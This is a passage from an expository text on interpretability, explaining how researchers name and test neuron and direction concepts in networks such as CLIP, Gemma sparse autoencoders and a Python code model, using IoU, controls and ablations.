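We can find out which of the three descriptions to keep by running the original and the changed network on these two photographs. If both photographs are members, the best description is a fourth one, "plane or blue sky". To test the shiny tube, we could add a photograph of a metal pipe.

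This is close to Räz's own answer, which is to combine methods systematically and use synthetic data sets. Combining methods helps because they have different weaknesses. Network Dissection can only return labels from a fixed list. Feature visualization generates an artificial image that strongly activates a neuron. It needs no list, but a person has to interpret the image. TCAV has no fixed list, but it only tests concepts that its user supplies.

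Räz expects this to solve the problem only partly. New photographs can separate "plane" from "shiny tube" only if somebody has thought of both. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument about scientific theories is similar. The best explanation on a list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list.

### Measuring agreement with a human category

The usual measure of agreement between a set of inputs $S$ and a human category $H$ is intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs in both divided by the number in at least one:

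$$\text{IoU}(S,H) = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|S \cup H|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of two sets is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no members in common. Suppose the dataset our 40 photographs came from contains 50 pictures of planes, 200 pictures of blue sky, and 42 pictures that show both. The IoU is 40/50 = 0.80 for "plane", 40/200 = 0.20 for "blue sky" and 40/42 = 0.95 for "plane in a blue sky". All 40 photographs fit all three descriptions, so we can distinguish the descriptions only by looking at photographs outside the concept set. The evidence against "plane" is thin, though, because it consists of eight photographs of planes without a blue sky.

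Network Dissection uses this measure to name single neurons. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes the method as treating each position in an image as a separate input. The method takes the positions where the neuron's response is in its top 0.5% as the activating set, compares them with regions that people have labelled, and names the set with the label that has the highest IoU.

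Mu and Andreas extended the method to combinations of labels joined by AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with single labels, keeps the ten best descriptions, adds another label to each, and repeats. They applied it to 512 neurons in a scene classifier, with 1,105 labels to choose from. The average IoU of the best description rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. For example, the best single label for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best longer description covered many kinds of sports field but excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17.

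These values are very low partly because of the 0.5% cut-off. If a label covers 5% of all positions, its IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even when every position in the neuron's set has that label. A low IoU may therefore mean that the neuron detects only part of a category.

A high IoU can also be misleading. Mu and Andreas studied a second network, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. The best description of its neuron 473 was roughly that the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". This description had an IoU of 0.586, yet they called the neuron's role unclear. Most sentences contain a noun, so the description probably fits most inputs. Two unrelated sets that each contain half of all inputs have an expected IoU of about one third, so we should compare an IoU with the value expected by chance.

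Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons of the scene classifier by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of labels and that the rest responded to at least some unrelated things. The best description of one meaningful neuron using the available labels was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The neuron seems to detect vertical rails, but the data had no label for them, so people found this description only by looking at the images.

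A component can also have a clear name without doing anything sensible. The scene classifier tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated its easily described neurons, but the sentence network tended to be less accurate on inputs that activated its own. Many of these neurons in the sentence network followed crude rules. One pushed the network towards answering "contradiction" when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second.

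### Detection, separation and approximation

In their set-based account of sparse autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways a model's set can match a human category. The model's set contains the inputs that activate a chosen autoencoder neuron, or that activate every neuron in a chosen group.

- Detection requires every example of the category to be in the model's set, apart from exceptions with zero probability. The set may contain other things too.
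- Separation requires the two sets to be the same on the data. The separation error is the probability that an input belongs to exactly one of them.
- Approximation also compares the two sets outside the data, and allows a stated amount of error.

We can apply these standards to the neuron $h_1$ of the two-neuron network, which is active on A, C and F. Of the six inputs, only A and C are in the category "$x_1$ is above 2". The neuron detects this category but doesn't separate it, because it is also active on F, which is outside the category. If the six inputs are equally likely, the separation error is 1/6. The category "$x_1$ is between 1.5 and 4" contains A, C and F, so $h_1$ separates it perfectly. But $h_1$ is also active on (50, 50), which is outside the category and far from the data. Under the standard of approximation, this is an error if we give such inputs any weight.

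Detection alone is very weak evidence for a name, because a neuron that is active on every input detects every category.

Geometry also limits which categories an autoencoder with ReLU neurons can separate. Each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the only inputs are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. No single neuron can separate {2}, but two together can if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. No group of neurons can separate {1, 3}, because any neuron active on both 1 and 3 is also active on 2. This limit applies to activating sets, but the concept set of a component in an early layer can have a more complicated shape, because later layers affect which inputs belong to it.

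Zhang and colleagues tested how well the sets match human categories, using 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. The categories were simple, such as all words and word fragments that begin with "b". For each letter, they took the most selective neuron that was active on at least 70% of the category. Only 5% of these neurons roughly matched their letter. The neuron for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and Zhang and colleagues think these neurons respond to something like "the letter near the start".

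Even that description is imperfect. A rule for the "b" neuron's set scored 0.93 on held-out examples, but its F1 score on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. F1, another measure of overlap, is twice the size of the intersection divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. An F1 of 0.55 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.38. A good score on held-out examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a description fits more varied inputs.

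Zhang and colleagues count a neuron's set as a concept whether or not people have a word for it, so in their view a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't make naming the set any easier, because we would still need some description of the set to predict its next member.

It also matters whether we start from the category or from the neurons. In artificial data with overlapping categories, Zhang and colleagues chose the best group of neurons for each category, then looked for the category that best described that group. When a category's neurons all activated throughout a second category too, the best description was a category other than the original in about 80% of cases. So it is unsafe to name a component after the category used to find it.

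### Components that respond to an absence

Some components are hard to name because they respond when something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this with a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and a second source that keeps the activation up when the concept is absent.

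For example, a neuron might help recognise Border Collies by computing $\max(0, c - 2s)$, where $c$ measures collie features and $s$ measures the snout of another breed, the Leonberger. The score is the neuron's output multiplied by an output weight of 1. The table shows the effect of strengthening either the output weight or the negative weight on $s$ by 20%.

| Picture | $c$ | $s$ | Score | Stronger output weight | Stronger negative weight |
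|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collie | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Collie, with part of a Leonberger | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Leonberger | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the concept set of the output weight contains the first two pictures, and looking at them would suggest "collie". The concept set of the negative weight contains only the second picture, where the score falls as the weight gets stronger. So the concept set of a single weight can show that the neuron depends on a breed being absent, but only if the data include pictures with both breeds. A picture with only a Leonberger doesn't help, because it keeps the neuron from activating at all.

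For each neuron or channel in the final layer, Hesse and colleagues created such mixed pictures by pasting a small patch into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs that activated it most. The table gives the average activation in three image classifiers.

| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Patch from a region with the lowest activation | Patch from a region with the highest activation |
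|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Random patches are an important control because any pasted patch makes a photograph look unnatural. They had little effect in VGG19 and ResNet-50, while the patches with the lowest activation suppressed most of the response. This is strong evidence that suppression is common in those two networks. We can't name the suppressing patterns from this result, because Hesse and colleagues chose the patches by activation, not content. In a few examples, the patterns came from related dog breeds, but Hesse and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as qualitative.

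When Mu and Andreas described a neuron as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the NOT meant only that the neuron's strong responses seldom overlapped with regions labelled "blue". A NOT in such a logical description is not evidence that the concept suppresses the neuron. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that followed NOT, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels.

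Overlooking an absence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which a coloured patch appeared next to every benign lesion but no malignant one. A standard correction stopped the classifier from counting the patch as evidence for "benign". But the corrected classifier recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Correcting for both the patch's presence and its absence raised this to 43%. On pictures without patches, the classifier with both corrections averaged 81% accuracy, the same as a classifier trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues conclude that this removes the bias, but the 43% result suggests that much of it remains.

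### Directions that resist a name

CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, so a photograph of a beach should lie near the words "ocean beach". In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) use this space to name parts of CLIP's weights without running the model on any images. For each attention head, they take the matrix that determines what information the head moves and split it into rank-one parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. They then describe each direction as a weighted sum of a few of the 1.35 million phrases in ConceptNet.

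Some of the resulting lists have an obvious theme. One consists of "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Gentile and colleagues label another list "miscellaneous objects". It contains "controlling wrist", "short jacket", "cool tankards", "small mug" and "wrist timepiece". Perhaps these are all things found near a hand, or perhaps we are seeing a theme that isn't there. For a third list, the best label they give is "steel + drink".

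None of Gentile and colleagues' methods reconstructed every direction perfectly, even with 50 phrases per direction. They suggest that some directions probably also carry information with no human meaning, but they did not test this. The right phrases may instead be missing from the collection, since larger collections gave better reconstructions. Translating a direction into the shared space also introduces errors, especially in earlier layers. The results show that some directions have no complete description in ConceptNet, but human concepts outside it might still fit them.

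Accuracy and coherence also conflict in these descriptions. Choosing the phrases closest to a direction gives coherent lists but poor reconstructions, while choosing phrases only to improve the reconstruction gives more accurate lists that are harder to understand. The method that Gentile and colleagues prefer favors phrases that resemble those already on the list. The lists are coherent partly because of this preference, so coherence alone is poor evidence that a name is right.

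The missing information may not matter much in practice. When Gentile and colleagues replaced the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions, CLIP classified images almost as well as before.

### Testing a proposed name

A name is a prediction about which inputs belong to a concept set, so we can test it on new inputs. Someone who hasn't seen the set uses the name to judge which of the new inputs belong to it, and we then run the changed network to see which ones do. The new inputs should be more varied than the original ones, because the rule for the letter "b" did well on held-out examples but badly on the whole vocabulary.

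New inputs also matter because a long search can find a good match by luck. If each label has a 1% chance of reaching a given IoU with an arbitrary set, we should expect about 11 of the 1,105 labels in Network Dissection's list to reach it. Combinations of ten labels allow vastly more attempts. The final score should therefore come from inputs the search did not use.

A second test is to choose random directions of the same length as the component, find their concept sets, and search for names in the same way. If those names fit equally well, the component's name probably reflects common themes in the data. Matena and Raffel showed their annotators random groups of inputs for a similar purpose.

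Gentile and colleagues used a random comparison to test what the names they assigned predict about CLIP's behaviour. They asked a language model which lists of phrases were about backgrounds or locations, removed the corresponding parts of CLIP's weights, and then tested the model on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of birds outside their natural habitat.

| Parts removed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
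|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Parts named after backgrounds or locations | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The names correctly predicted which parts made CLIP rely on the background. This is good evidence for the names as a group, though some individual names could still be wrong.

The third test uses inputs that lack the named property but are otherwise similar to those in the concept set. For "plane", we could edit the plane out of each photograph and leave the sky. If the edited photographs stay in the concept set, the name is wrong. Editing can leave visible traces, so we should also edit out something irrelevant, such as a cloud, for comparison.

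Finally, a name should still hold after reasonable changes to the method. In the two-neuron network, raising the threshold $\tau$ from 0.05 to 0.2 while keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 shrinks the score-change set of $h_1$ from {A, C, F} to {A, C} (IoU 0.67). The cut-off moves to 2, so the description "$x_1$ is above 1.25" no longer holds, though the vaguer "$x_1$ is large" is still correct. We should also repeat the test with other data, because annotators gave the same directions in BERT different meanings depending on the data set.

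Training seeds, the random numbers that determine how training starts, are harder to deal with. If we train the network again with a different seed, neuron 12 in the new network may be unrelated to neuron 12 in the old one. But we can run both networks on the same inputs and match each component in one network with the component in the other whose concept set gives the highest IoU. With thousands of candidates, some matches will have a high IoU by chance, so this test also needs a random comparison.

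Gentile and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained on similar data produced entirely different sets of directions, but they found attention heads specialised in colours in CLIP models of three sizes. A broad theme may therefore be more stable than any particular component. A name that doesn't carry over to a retrained network may still be right for the original one, but it describes that network rather than the task.

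### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, applies several of these controls to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The method starts from a named element of Python, such as the `for` loop, and measures how strongly each of the model's 147,456 neurons responds to it.

Wilam generates three sets of short programs. Set A contains `for` loops. Set B contains the same word in other roles, for example in a comment or as part of a name. Set C is ordinary code. A program chooses the surrounding details, such as variable names and nesting, at the rates found in about 253,000 real Python files. The profile of a neuron with activation $x$ is

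$$\operatorname{mean}_A(z) - \operatorname{mean}_B(z), \qquad z = \frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's average and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position. If a neuron's average is 3.4 on A and 2.4 on B, and $\sigma_0$ is 0.5 throughout, its profile is 2. Subtracting the average for B removes the response to the word itself and leaves the response to its role as a loop.

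Wilam then draws sets A and B a second time, with different surroundings, to see how much the profile changes by chance. The two profiles were very similar, with a median cosine of 0.986, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Wilam also shuffles the labels A and B. For all 31 elements tested this way, the real profile was at least seven times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

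To test whether the neurons matter, Wilam removed the 5% with the largest profiles and, for comparison, random sets of the same size. In the model at the end of pretraining, removing the selected neurons did more damage than removing random ones for 14 of 16 elements, at positions where the grammar determines what comes next. The median extra loss was 0.40, equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct continuation by about a third.

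The profiles also show that "the word *for*" would be a poor name for these neurons. Python uses the word both in loops and in comprehensions, which build a list in a single line. The top 5% of neurons for the two uses overlapped by about 26%, compared with 5% expected for two random selections and 87% for the two draws for the loop.

The main weakness is that the results depend on the mixture of programs. Changing how often different surroundings appeared moved the typical profile 2.34 times as far as drawing new programs from the same mixture did. For eight elements, including the `for` loop, sets A and B also differed in their neighbouring statements by more than Wilam's limit. A profile therefore describes the response to loops in one specified kind of code.

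Wilam's method finds neurons for a given name and measures activations, whereas we want to name a given component and we measure changes in the output. The same programs would still work for concept sets. If we think a component's concept is "loop", we can change the component slightly and count the outputs that change in each set. Changes in 70% of the outputs for set A and 5% for set B would support the name. Changes in 70% and 65% would suggest that the component depends mostly on the word, or on something else that the two sets share.
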